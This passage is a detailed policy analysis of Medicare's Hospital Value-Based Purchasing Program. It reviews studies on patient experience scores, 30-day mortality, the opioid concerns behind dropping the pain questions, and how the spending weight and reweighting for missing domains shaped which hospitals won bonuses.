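Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*, followed the 3,452 hospitals that reported HCAHPS results in every year from 2008 to 2014. The share of patients who rated their hospital 9 or 10 rose by 1.49 percentage points a year before 2011, when results began to count towards payment, and by 0.55 points a year afterwards. The Commonwealth Fund, which supported the work, gives the total gain for the whole period as 6.1 points.

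A slowdown alone proves little, because scores may have been levelling off anyway. Papanicolas and colleagues therefore compared 3,033 hospitals in the programme with 419 outside it. The comparison group consisted of 379 critical access hospitals, which are very small and rural, and 40 hospitals in Maryland, which has its own payment system and quality incentives.

| Yearly gain in the overall rating | Before | After | Change |
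|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the programme | 1.51 | 0.56 | −0.95 |
| Exempt hospitals | 1.28 | 0.47 | −0.81 |

Progress slowed in both groups, and by 0.14 points a year more in the hospitals with money at stake. If the programme had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time (*p* = 0.49). The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.2, so the programme could have added perhaps a quarter of a point a year, but probably not much more.

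The team also ran the comparison on whether patients would recommend the hospital, a measure CMS publishes but does not tie to payment. If hospitals had coached patients on the paid questions, the overall rating might have improved more than the recommendation measure, but the estimate was −0.14 for both. This is a weak test, since a patient who rates a hospital 10 will nearly always recommend it too. Of the other survey measures, only cleanliness differed between the groups, with progress slowing more in the programme hospitals.

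Hospitals with the lowest scores at the start gained the most. In the lowest quarter in 2008, an average of 51.7% of patients gave a 9 or 10. That share rose by ten points over the period, compared with 1.3 points in the top quarter. The improvement points in the payment formula, which CMS designed with low-scoring hospitals in mind, probably don't explain the gain, because most of it came before 2011 and the low scorers in the programme did no better than exempt hospitals. Some of the gain was probably also regression to the mean, since most hospitals selected for a bad year will do better the next.

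Andrew Ryan and colleagues at the University of Michigan reached the same result with a different method. They matched programme hospitals with critical access hospitals that had performed similarly before the payments began, and followed them through the first four years. On a combined measure of patient experience, the programme hospitals ended 0.09 standard deviations behind their matches (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.12). A standard deviation here is the typical spread between hospitals. On clinical process, such as giving the right drug on time, they were 0.08 standard deviations ahead, and that interval also included zero.

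*Association of the Medicare Value-Based Purchasing Program With Changes in Patient Care* has the longest series, covering 2,266 hospitals up to June 2019. It compares safety-net hospitals, defined as the quarter with the highest score on Medicare's index of low-income patients, with the rest. Overall ratings at safety-net hospitals rose by 1.84% a year before July 2011 and 0.49% a year afterwards, while growth at the other hospitals slowed from 1.84% to 0.42%. The gap between the two groups did not close over eight years of payments. Because every hospital studied was in the programme, the study can't show what the payments did overall, only that the slower growth after 2011 lasted.

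### Deaths from three conditions

From fiscal 2014, the payment score included deaths within 30 days among Medicare patients admitted for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Jose Figueroa led the first large study of the programme's effect on these deaths. According to *Pay for performance worked this time, right?*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, the study compared 2,919 hospitals in the programme with 1,348 outside it, using data on more than 2.4 million patients from 2008 to 2013. Before the programme, the death rate for the three conditions fell by 0.13 percentage points a quarter in participating hospitals and 0.14 in the others. After it began, the rate fell by 0.03 points a quarter in participating hospitals and 0.01 in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and no subgroup of hospitals did better.

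Figueroa's team was discouraged that the programme had not reduced deaths, because CMS had already changed the design that critics blamed for the failure of an earlier Medicare demonstration. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for single-payer insurance, reprints the team's comments in *Medicare’s Hospital Value-Based Purchasing program has not improved mortality outcomes*. The demonstration, on which CMS modelled the programme, had also failed to improve outcomes. Critics said that because it paid hospitals only for reaching a set level, weak hospitals had no hope of a bonus and strong ones had no need to change. CMS then added points for improvement and made the programme compulsory.

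Ryan's team found one exception, in pneumonia. Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019), in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, tested the same three conditions without using exempt hospitals. They divided 1,902 hospitals in the programme by their dependence on Medicare. Medicare patients accounted for an average of 61% of bed days in the high-dependence group and 41% in the low-dependence group. If the payments work, hospitals that depend more on Medicare should respond more strongly. The table gives each study's estimate of the extra change in 30-day deaths, in percentage points, with its confidence interval.

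| Condition | Michigan team: programme against exempt hospitals | Banerjee and colleagues: high against low Medicare share |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.28 (−1.72 to 1.15) | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.19) |
| Heart failure | −0.21 (−0.53 to 0.11) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) |
| Pneumonia | −0.43 (−0.71 to −0.15) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.27) |

Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to settle much. In the heart attack row, the Michigan interval runs from 17 fewer deaths per thousand patients to 12 more, which is compatible with either a large benefit or real harm. Few tiny rural hospitals treat enough heart attacks to have a usable death rate, and the Michigan team's matched control groups had as few as 31 hospitals.

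The pneumonia result is harder to dismiss. It amounts to about four fewer deaths per thousand patients, from a base of roughly 114, and it would remain statistically significant after correction for testing five outcomes. But Banerjee and colleagues did not find it. In their sample, Medicare patients filled 46% of bed days on average. If the programme cut pneumonia deaths by 0.43 percentage points at that exposure, and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, then death rates should have fallen by about 0.19 points more at hospitals with 20 points more exposure. The largest improvement within the interval in the table is well below that. The proportional assumption is rough, and the published death rates pool three years of patients, which spreads any change across the years. When Banerjee and colleagues looked only at results from 2014 on, where the pooling matters less, they still found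 no meaningful change.

Part of the Michigan gain may come from how hospitals recorded diagnoses. Before 2016, a hospital could keep a very sick pneumonia patient out of its pneumonia death rate by listing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as the main diagnosis and pneumonia second. That year, CMS widened its definition of a pneumonia admission to include some of these patients. Medicare also pays more for a sepsis stay, but critical access hospitals, which Medicare pays based on their costs, had less reason to code that way. This explanation of the pneumonia result is a guess.

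### What the comparisons cannot separate

Most bonuses and penalties came to less than half of one percent each year, according to a GAO report that predates the one on the domain weights. For a hospital with the average $39 million in base payments, half of one percent is just under $200,000, spread over every measure in the score. Hospital officials told GAO that the programme reinforced quality work already under way and did not lead to major changes. In *Study*, a University of Michigan news article by Thomas, Justin Dimick, the senior member of Ryan's team, blames both the size of the incentives and the complexity of the measures, which he thinks clinicians need to be able to understand. The studies therefore cover only modest payments tied to a complicated formula. A larger or simpler reward might do more, but it might also invite more gaming.

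The exempt hospitals are an imperfect comparison group. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and report voluntarily, so those that do report may be more motivated to improve, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Maryland's hospitals had their own incentives. Papanicolas and colleagues found the same result after matching hospitals on size, ownership, region and teaching status. This gives some support to the finding, but matching excluded most of the large city hospitals that treat most patients.

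Both groups had also been publishing their results for years. Nancy Foster, a vice president of the American Hospital Association, made this point when she said the Michigan findings "should not be surprising" (AHA 2017). Her argument has some force, since the biggest survey gains came in the first years after CMS began publishing HCAHPS scores. These studies estimate the effect of adding financial incentives to public reporting, so they can't show whether measuring patient experience was worthwhile.

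The readmissions penalty ran at the same time and covered the same three conditions, and the penalty for hospital-acquired conditions followed in fiscal 2015. Critical access hospitals were outside both, so a comparison with them captures the combined effect of all three programmes. A comparison by Medicare share has the same problem. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* shows how hard it is to separate the effects on pneumonia. Deaths in hospital were already falling before the readmissions programme, and deaths in the 30 days after discharge were already rising. Neither trend reversed afterwards, while readmissions began to drop.

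Waters, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*, assessed the three programmes together, using hospital records from 14 states between 2007 and 2016. For each measure, they compared the trend in the year before CMS announced that the measure would count with the trend in the year after the announcement. Deaths in hospital from pneumonia had been falling by 5.5 per thousand patients a year and then rose by 1.4. Deaths from heart failure had been falling by 2.6 and then rose by 0.5. Of the safety measures, five improved, five got worse and three showed no clear change.

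Waters and colleagues urge CMS to redesign the programmes partly because of a potential increase in mortality, but the evidence for harm is weak. The yearly fall in death rates for stroke, which none of the three programmes targeted, also shrank, from 6.0 per thousand to 0.4. Patients without Medicare showed much the same pattern, so a broader cause seems likely. The pneumonia figure also conflicts with the readmissions study, in which risk-adjusted rates of death in hospital kept falling after the penalties began.

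*How Hospitals Respond to Value-based Payment* (2022), from the health policy news organisation Tradeoffs, summarises a more favourable study. It found that between 2015 and 2018 hospitals improved on outcomes that brought them more money, and improved more where they faced strong competition. This need not contradict the null results. A study of this kind tests whether hospitals shift effort towards better-paid measures within the programme, which they can do without changing their total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts much the same for a worker with a fixed number of hours.

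If payment did not raise survey scores relative to those of exempt hospitals, it can't have produced much successful coaching of patients either. But hospitals can do harm in chasing a score even if the score doesn't change, and doctors made this complaint about the questions on pain.

### The fear about pain scores

Until fiscal 2018, pain management was one of the eight survey dimensions in the payment score. The survey asked patients who had needed medicine for pain how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Only "Always" counted in the published top-box score. Many American doctors worried that the quickest way to try for an "Always" was to prescribe a strong opioid.

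Hospitals were under pressure to treat pain before the programme began. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards for assessing pain in response to evidence that hospitals undertreated it. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, a guide for surgical teams, describes how pain then became the "fifth vital sign", alongside blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and temperature, when doctors misunderstood how addictive opioids were. Any rise in prescribing after 2012 therefore had several possible causes.

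Clinicians often blamed the payment link, and several interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* named it along with the pain standards. One hospitalist (a doctor who looks after inpatients) believed that "a hospital does not get paid" unless it controls pain well, and described the resulting attitude as "doesn't matter what dose of pain medication we use". KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* opens with an emergency doctor in Maine whose patients want to know if they will get a pill. That example fits the programme badly because patients who go home from the emergency department without staying overnight never receive HCAHPS.

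The hospitalist also had the rule wrong, because the hospital always got paid and only a small part of the payment depended on pain scores. At the invented hospital with $40 million in base payments, one point of the total score is worth $25,000. With eight dimensions and a 25% weight on patient experience, raising pain management from the median to the benchmark would bring in about $56,000 a year. The gain would be larger if pain were the hospital's weakest dimension, because of the consistency points, but it would still be small compared with the cost of a single serious overdose.

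Hospitals can turn a weak national incentive into a strong personal one by tying individual doctors' pay to survey scores. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2016), which represents hospitalists, told CMS that many hospitals did this and that it feared dangerous prescribing as a result. CMS had advised against the practice, but nothing in the payment rules prevented it. In webinar slides published by Quality Reporting Center (2016), CMS warned that comparing wards or members of staff by HCAHPS scores is unreliable without large samples, and that it did not write the questions to fit individual doctors or nurses.

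### What the prescribing studies found

The fear is that more opioids produce better pain scores and that payment led doctors to prescribe more, whether or not doing so improved scores. Researchers have mostly tested the first claim.

Jay Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals from 2012 to 2014, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*. They used insurance claims to total the opioids each patient collected in the 30 days after going home, in morphine equivalents, and ranked hospitals by the average. The pain management score was 69.5 in the fifth of hospitals that prescribed least and 69.1 in the fifth that prescribed most. Michigan OPEN, a group that works to reduce opioid prescribing, concludes in *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores* that doctors can write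 smaller first prescriptions without hurting their hospital's payments.

That is reassuring about take-home pills. It is weaker evidence about pain treatment in the hospital, because the survey asks about pain *during the stay* and Lee's team counted drugs that patients collected afterward. The study also compares hospital averages, and it covers only 47 hospitals.

*Receipt of opioids and patient care experiences among nonsurgical hospitalized adults* found no association between receiving opioids and patients' reports of their care. It notes that some previous studies had found one, and suggests that surgical and nonsurgical patients may experience pain differently.

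A null result of this kind could hide a real effect of opioids on the score. Patients in the worst pain get the most opioids and are also the least likely to say that staff always controlled their pain, which lowers the measured association. A doctor deciding about one patient wants to know whether that patient would have answered differently on a higher dose, and comparisons between different patients can't quite show that.

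Neither study tested whether payment changed prescribing, because neither compared prescribing before and after the payments began. The evidence that it did is mostly testimony. *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals' Medicare Reimbursements* (Liu, Gauri and Jindal, 2020) also reports that doctors felt pressure to prescribe. This testimony has some value, because doctors who believed that pain scores decided whether the hospital got paid could have prescribed more without raising scores. That would produce a flat relation between opioids and scores.

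### CMS takes pain out of the payment score

CMS defended the questions at first. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, one Medicare official wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that nothing in the survey suggests opioids are the preferred way to control pain. The wording doesn't favor opioids, but the survey rewarded hospitals when patients said their pain was "well controlled", and opioids were the fastest way many wards had to achieve that.

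In April 2016 the American Hospital Association asked CMS to suspend the use of the pain questions in payment while it studied the problem. The association wanted the survey to keep asking about pain and CMS to keep publishing the answers, and it expected redesigned questions to return to the payment formula in time (AHA, 2016). CMS proposed removing the questions from the formula that summer and made the change final on November 1. In its announcement, CMS acknowledged that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing, but said it was acting to remove any financial pressure that clinicians "may feel" (CMS, 2016).

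CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) confirms that the removal took effect with fiscal 2018. Fiscal 2018 payments were based on patients treated in calendar 2016, so ten months of the performance period had passed when CMS finalised the rule. During those months, doctors had worked under an incentive that ultimately did not affect payment.

The pain questions stayed in the survey and the public ratings for the time being, according to *Pain Management Survey Questions Will No Longer Impact Inpatient CMS Hospital Reimbursement*, a notice from the American Occupational Therapy Association. Meanwhile, CMS tested replacements on patients at 51 hospitals. It chose two questions, which ask how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and how often staff discussed how to treat it. The share of patients who answered "Always" was 58.7%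 for the first and 55.0% for the second. With 300 completed surveys, the two questions together reliably distinguished between hospitals.

Changing the questions changed what a hospital could do to score well. "How often was your pain well controlled?" measures an outcome that a larger dose may improve. "How often did staff talk with you about how much pain you had?" measures what staff do, so no drug improves the score. But a nurse who asks about pain on every round will score well even if nothing else follows. The new pair of questions therefore replaced a risk of overtreatment with a risk that staff ask about pain without acting on the answers. That seems better, given the harm opioids can do.

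Awesome Capital's *CMS plans to cut pain management questions from patient experience survey* (2018), a blog's copy of a trade news story, reports that, on the recommendation of the White House commission on the opioid crisis, CMS proposed dropping even the gentler pain questions from the survey only months after introducing them. None of the nine dimensions that CMS will score in fiscal 2030 is about pain.

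Some of the incentive to control pain remained after these changes, because the overall hospital rating still affects payment. In CMS's own tests, patients who gave better answers on pain also rated the hospital higher overall. The old questions, on pain control and help with pain, had a stronger independent association with that rating than the new ones did. A patient in severe pain can therefore still lower the hospital's score, though the score no longer has a separate pain measure.

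### Whether deaths and safety could have offset the incentive

The payment score was already a composite when doctors complained about the survey's pain questions, and the survey counted for only a quarter of it. In principle, if a hospital sedated patients to please them, worse results on safety or deaths would offset its gain on pain. Whether that happened depends on which harms the other measures could record.

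| Possible harm from overprescribing | Measure in the score that could record it |
|---|---|
| Breathing failure after planned surgery | One component of the patient safety composite |
| A fall in hospital that breaks a hip | One component of the patient safety composite |
| Death within 30 days | Only after heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia |
| Long-term opioid use that began in hospital | None |
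| Overdose months after discharge | None |
| Pills that reach somebody else | None |

The measures could detect only some of the immediate harm on the ward, and only weakly, because each component was a small part of one safety measure. They missed the harms behind the opioid epidemic, which occur later and at home. The death rates also leave out many of the patients surveyed, because they count only Medicare patients with one of three medical conditions. HCAHPS goes to adults of all ages, including young surgical patients whose first opioid may be the one they get after an operation.

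The spending measure would not have helped either. It leaves out prescriptions that patients collect from a pharmacy, which a separate part of Medicare covers, and the set price for a hospital stay includes drugs given on the ward. In its *Mandated report* (2019), MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, examined whether this set price favours opioids. It found cheap and expensive drugs among both opioids and alternatives, and no clear incentive to choose either. It added that other factors, including patient experience, may influence clinicians more than price does.

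MedPAC also found that Medicare monitored opioid use only through its pharmacy drug benefit. It had no similar tracking for hospital care, so the score would have needed a new measure of opioid harm. The commission suggested three ways to begin. Medicare could have hospitals file a record for each drug, have them list pain drugs on their claims, or trace patients' later prescriptions back to the hospital that started them. Only tracing would capture the most important harm, but it would have to be done carefully, because hospitals that treat many trauma or cancer patients will rightly start more people on opioids.

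In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, CMS could not reward the neglected task, safe prescribing, because it had no measure of it. Instead, it used another of their remedies and cut the reward for the competing task, pain control. CMS and the hospital association both said during this change that pain control is part of good care. But since fiscal 2018, a hospital that leaves patients in pain has lost money only to the extent that those patients give it a lower overall rating.

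## Which hospitals were paid, and what the weights imply

Through fiscal 2014, every domain in the Total Performance Score measured care, so a hospital could make up for bad care only with good care on other measures. In fiscal 2015 CMS added Medicare spending per beneficiary, with a weight of 20%, which let hospitals also make up for bad care with low spending.

### Bonuses for cheap hospitals

A University of Michigan study led by Anup Das compared bonuses at 2,679 hospitals in fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2015. The share of low-spending hospitals that won a bonus rose from 38% to 100%, according to the university's *New Medicare incentive rewards some hospitals whose quality doesn’t measure up*. The share rose from zero to 17% among low-quality hospitals and fell from 47% to 35% among high-spending hospitals. Large hospitals became more likely to face a penalty, partly because they spent nearly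 $5,700 more than others on average.

KFF Health News' *Medicare Pays Bonuses To 231 Hospitals With Lower Quality* describes the hospitals that made up the 17%. Their patients cost Medicare nearly $16,000 on average, about $2,300 less than patients at the other hospitals that won bonuses. They also had higher death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia than half of the other hospitals in the programme, followed recommended procedures less often, and got weaker survey ratings on communication, responsiveness and pain. Low cost therefore made up for poor patient experience as well as poor outcomes. Das called the shortfall in quality small but significant.

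The bonuses were also small, averaging 0.18% of Medicare payments, compared with 1.40% to 1.77% for the hospitals that combined the highest quality with the lowest spending. The new score still ranked the best hospitals highest, and the problem was lower in the ranking.

Adding spending to the score could make a difference because low-spending hospitals were not consistently good hospitals. Das's team wrote that quality "had a weak and inconsistent association with spending", as quoted in the American Hospital Association's *Not all bonuses in 2015 Hospital VBP program associated with higher quality*. *Associations between Hospital Quality Outcomes and Medicare Spending per Beneficiary* tested 15 outcome measures and also found no association with spending for most of them. For some measures, higher spending went with worse outcomes.

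A domain's effective weight is how much it moves the final score, as opposed to the share the rules give it. It depends partly on how the domain relates to the others, since a domain unrelated to them reorders hospitals more than one that ranks hospitals similarly. It also depends on how widely hospitals' scores are spread. GAO found that on the spending domain, more than 40% of hospitals scored zero and the median was only 10 out of 100, yet some scored 80 or 100, which gave them a large advantage over nearly all other hospitals.

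### How many winners were below the median

GAO's 2017 audit covered more hospitals and more years. GAO subtracted the spending points from each hospital's total, called the remainder the composite quality score, and counted the hospitals that received a bonus with a quality score below the median. There were none in fiscal 2014, before spending counted toward the total.

| Fiscal year | Hospitals | Bonus winners | Winners below median quality | Fewest possible, given the number of winners |
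|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3,073 | 1,702 | 304 | 165 |
| 2016 | 3,036 | 1,801 | 372 | 283 |
| 2017 | 2,952 | 1,609 | 345 | 133 |

GAO did not calculate the last column, which is simple arithmetic. When 1,702 of 3,073 hospitals win bonuses, some winners must be below the median, however good the score is, because only about half of hospitals can be at or above it. The figure for fiscal 2014 is zero because quality was the whole score that year and only 46% of hospitals won, so no hospital below the median could win.

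GAO's figure, that about 20% of winners had below-median quality, therefore overstates the effect of the spending measure, especially in fiscal 2016. The measure still had some effect, since fiscal 2017 had 212 more low-quality winners than there had to be. It may also have raised the number of winners, because small hospitals tend to score well on it and a bonus depends on beating an average in which large hospitals count for more.

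### Two hospitals with nearly the same total

GAO illustrated the problem with two real hospitals from fiscal 2017, both of which won a bonus.

| Domain and weight | Hospital A: score | Points | Hospital B: score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical process, 5% | 85 | 4.25 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Patient experience, 25% | 31 | 7.75 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Clinical outcomes, 25% | 60 | 15.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Safety, 20% | 65 | 13.00 | 100 | 20.00 |
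| Quality subtotal | | 40.00 | | 25.50 |
| Spending, 25% | 20 | 5.00 | 80 | 20.00 |
| Total | | 45.00 | | 45.50 |

Hospital B scored zero on outcomes and half as much as Hospital A on patient experience, but it led by 60 points on spending. At a weight of 25%, that lead added 15 points, just enough to offset A's 14.5-point lead on quality. If the four quality domains keep their relative weights, the hospitals tie when spending counts for about 24%, and Hospital A would have won comfortably at the 20% weight used in fiscal 2015.

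A geometric mean with the same weights would also have separated them, giving A about 40 and B zero. But it would give zero to every hospital that scored nothing on spending, more than 40% of the total, so CMS couldn't adopt it without first changing the scales. A minimum quality threshold for bonuses, which Das's team proposed, would be simpler. KFF Health News notes that Medicare's accountable care organisations, groups of providers that share in the savings they make, already get no bonus if their quality is substandard.

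### Hospitals with missing domains

Because CMS spreads the weight of a missing domain over the others, each remaining weight becomes

new weight = old weight / sum of the weights that remain.

GAO's Hospital C had no score for outcomes or safety, which together carried 45% of the weight. The remaining weights were scaled up to total 100%, so spending and patient experience each rose from 25% to 45.45% (25/55). Hospital C scored a perfect 100 on spending and 32 on patient experience, for a total of 65.45, over 20 points above Hospital A's. In the extreme case, a hospital in fiscal 2016 with scores only for clinical process (10%) and spending (25%) would have had a spending weight of 71% (25/35).

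In fiscal 2017, 68% of hospitals with missing scores won a bonus, compared with 50% of hospitals with complete scores. Of the 345 low-quality hospitals that won a bonus that year, 182 had no score in at least one quality domain. These 182 hospitals typically received a bonus of 0.74%, compared with 0.54% for winners overall.

GAO's way of measuring quality exaggerates this part of the problem. Hospital C scored 20.00 on quality against a median of 29.03, but after CMS moved weight to spending, C could score at most 54.55 points on quality, while a hospital with every domain could score 75. C averaged about 37 out of 100 across the quality domains it had. The median score is equivalent to about 39 for a hospital with every domain, and Hospital B averaged about 34. So C was close to the middle on quality, and some of the 182 may have been too. The stronger part of GAO's complaint is that the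 reweighting still gave C a very large reward for low spending.

### What CMS said and what it changed

CMS told KFF Health News in 2016 that it would consider denying bonuses to hospitals below the national median for quality. That November, in a report to Congress, it defended the existing design and called 75% for quality and 25% for spending a balanced split. The next year, GAO recommended reducing the disproportionate effect of spending on the total score and changing the reweighting. The health department, which includes CMS, replied that it would examine both recommendations but would have to check any new weights for harmful effects and put them through the usual rulemaking.

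GAO now lists both recommendations as "Closed – Implemented", which is generous. In 2019 CMS proposed removing the safety domain and giving more weight to clinical care, but it kept the existing weights after critics objected that the change would hurt small and rural hospitals and its own analysis showed the same. GAO instead based the status on a revised spending measure, which CMS adopted for public reporting in 2023 and planned to add to the payment score later. A better spending measure could be useful, but it doesn't change the weight given to spending.

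GAO acknowledges that CMS did not directly revise its method for handling missing domains, but credits it with other steps that soften the effect. One is the rule that a hospital needs scores in three domains instead of two. However, that rule was already in force in fiscal 2017, when GAO found the gap between 68% and 50%. Another is the health equity adjustment, which CMS withdrew before it affected any payment. A third, a new sepsis measure that may let more hospitals get a safety score, is still in place.

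Even so, the worst cases have disappeared, mostly because the domains changed. There are now four equally weighted domains, and a hospital must have scores in at least three, so spending can count for at most a third of its score.

### The price of one patient's outcome

GAO looked at which hospitals won. Edward Norton, an economist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know what the formula pays a hospital for a better result with one patient. Norton, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, start from the observation that Medicare now in effect pays for a stay twice. It pays the set price at once, and about two years later it pays the hospital slightly more or less for *all* its patients because of how this one fared:

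total payment = price of the stay + δ² × marginal future reimbursement,

where δ discounts the money for each year of delay. To find the marginal future reimbursement, they multiply five effects together:

1. how much this patient changes the hospital's result on a measure
2. how many points that change is worth
3. how much those points add to the Total Performance Score
4. how much the score adds to the bonus percentage
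5. how many dollars the percentage is worth, given the hospital's Medicare income

They then add up the results for every measure the patient affects. The last three steps are linear, but the second isn't, because points start at a threshold, stop rising at a benchmark and depend on the hospital's own past performance.

For the invented hospital with $40 million in base payments, one point on a death rate is worth about $10,400. If it treats 300 heart failure patients in the period that counts, one more death raises its death rate by a third of a percentage point. If the threshold and benchmark are three percentage points apart, that increase lowers its score by one achievement point and its payment by about $10,400. The payment does not change if the hospital was already doing worse than the threshold and had not improved. The dollar effect of one death is roughly the same at hospitals of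 different sizes, because at a larger hospital one death changes the rate less but the bonus percentage applies to more money.

Norton and colleagues ran this calculation for real hospitals in Michigan, the only state for which they had the patient records. One more death would have brought no penalty at 17 of 50 hospitals for heart attack, 33 of 73 for heart failure and 25 of 75 for pneumonia. Where there was a penalty, the largest was $44,683, and Norton (2024), in *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, puts the median at less than $10,000. The team used fractional points, whereas CMS rounds to whole points, but rounding gave similar results.

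For heart failure and pneumonia, the hospitals that faced no penalty tended to have the worst survival. On heart failure they averaged 0.6 achievement points out of ten, so they had almost no points left to lose. This weakens the argument that counting deaths in the score balances the survey. At a hospital with a high death rate, one more death may not reduce payment, while a better survey result still increases it.

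The team also used national data for fiscal 2015 to calculate how much a hospital's total score would rise if it climbed a tenth of the national ranking on one measure, for example from the 24th percentile to the 14th. On average, the climb added 3.06 points for spending, 0.75 for heart attack deaths and 0.50 for patients' overall rating of the hospital. Spending had a smaller nominal weight that year than patient experience, 20% against 30%, but it was the only measure in its domain, so the same climb added about six times as many points for spending as for the overall rating.

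### Whether hospitals followed the money

If hospitals respond to these incentives, they should improve most on the measures where they have the most to gain. Norton reports that 7 of 15 measures moved this way to a statistically significant degree. The 2016 draft lists 18 measures. Seven moved significantly as predicted, including the overall rating, discharge information, doctor communication, pain management and heart attack survival. Two, nurse communication and spending, moved significantly in the opposite direction. With 18 tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result, far fewer than seven.

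The pattern may still not be a response to money. The hospitals with nothing to gain on the overall rating were mostly already at the top, with 86% of patients giving a 9 or 10 compared with 69% elsewhere. For heart attacks, the hospitals with the most to gain had the lowest survival. Regression to the mean would move both groups towards the average the next year, regardless of payment. The regressions in the draft control for size, ownership and the previous bonus but not for the hospital's starting result on the measure, so regression to the mean could account for part of the pattern.

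Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, a follow-up with the same main title, used data from 2015 to 2018 on about 2,700 hospitals and looked only at spending and the three survival rates. Hospitals' response jumped as soon as the incentive rose above zero and was not proportional to the money, and they think CMS should make sure that nearly every hospital has something to gain. They also found a strong correlation in hospitals' results from year to year, which leaves less room for drift. But drift would produce roughly the same jump between hospitals with no incentive and all the others if many of the hospitals with no incentive are at the top.

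### Lives against dollars

A hospital can earn the same points by preventing deaths or by saving Medicare money, so the formula implicitly puts a dollar value on preventing deaths. Norton, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Medicare’s Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Values Quality over QALYs*, estimated that value for 2,814 hospitals. They converted lower death rates into quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in perfect health, and compared them with the savings that earn the same points. A hospital had to save Medicare about $1.2 million to match the reward for one QALY, which is 6 to 24 times the $50,000 to $200,000 per QALY usually considered good value for medical treatment.

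Norton and colleagues conclude that the programme overvalues quality relative to savings, while GAO concluded almost the opposite, that spending had too much influence. Both can be right because they measured different things. GAO looked at how far the spending domain changes a hospital's place in the ranking, and Norton's team looked at how much money a hospital has to save to earn a point. The spending measure covers most of a hospital's Medicare patients, while the death rates covered three conditions, so even a small move on the spending scale probably requires large savings. Norton's estimate also puts a monetary value only on deaths, not on patient experience, for which there is no agreed value.

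### The weights patients would choose

Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch (2023), in *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care*, surveyed 1,025 people on Medicare in March 2022 to find out how much weight patients give each domain. Respondents chose repeatedly between two imaginary hospitals, which differed in their star ratings on the four domains, their distance and what the patient would have to pay. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each star rating raised or lowered the chance that a person picked a hospital. A domain's weight is the gap between its one-star and five-star effects, divided by the sum of the gaps for all four domains. For clinical outcomes, the effect rose from −1.89 at one star to 1.36 at five stars, a gap of 3.25 out of a total of about 6.6, or 49%.

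*What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* reports the same survey's results as the extra dollars people would pay for a hospital with one more star.

| Domain | CMS's weight | Beneficiaries' weight | Value of one more star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical outcomes | 25% | 49% | $1,698 |
| Safety | 25% | 22% | $615 |
| Patient experience | 25% | 21% | $691 |
| Spending | 25% | 8% | $218 |

Beneficiaries and CMS disagree most about the weights for outcomes and spending. Beneficiaries would cut patient experience by only four percentage points and safety by three. The disagreement over spending is unsurprising, since a patient choosing a hospital has little reason to care what Medicare pays for the stay. Trenaman and colleagues suggest a compromise in which Medicare sets the weight of spending and beneficiaries set the other three. If spending stayed at 25%, outcomes would get about 40%,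 safety 18% and patient experience 17%.

People answering such a survey may imagine that a hospital with one star for outcomes is far deadlier than one with five, when the real difference may be a few deaths per hundred patients. If so, the 49% is too high as a guide to weighting real scores. The survey was also only in English, which left out some people Medicare covers.

The dollar study found that beneficiaries generally valued a poor hospital becoming average more than an average hospital becoming excellent. CMS's achievement points nearly reverse this preference, because a hospital earns none until it reaches the median. Improvement points partly offset this, but hospitals earn them for progress anywhere on the scale, not specifically for getting out of the bottom half.

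Using the beneficiaries' weights in fiscal 2019 would have moved nearly $86 million between hospitals, under 5% of the roughly $1.9 billion pool. About 1,830 hospitals would have lost an average of $47,000 each, and 922 would have gained an average of $93,000. Of the hospitals that would have lost money, 37% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 8% of those that would have gained, which were also more likely to be safety-net hospitals. Of the 157 rural hospitals in the comparison, 147 would have lost money, which fits GAO's finding that small rural hospitals do well on spending and patient experience. CMS would therefore have faced the same rural objection that ended its 2019 proposal.

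### The wrong winners, or hospitals working the formula

The complaint that the score rewarded the wrong hospitals is easily confused with the complaint that hospitals deliberately exploited it.

The evidence for the first is good, though it depends on what the programme is for. CMS said it wanted to reward high-quality care at lower cost, and by that standard Hospital B should not have beaten Hospital A. A payer that mostly wanted savings might not mind. Chance also affected the payments. Darden, McCarthy and Barrette (2018), in *Who Pays in Pay for Performance?*, cite work finding that a hospital's bonus or penalty was largely due to luck rather than its underlying quality.

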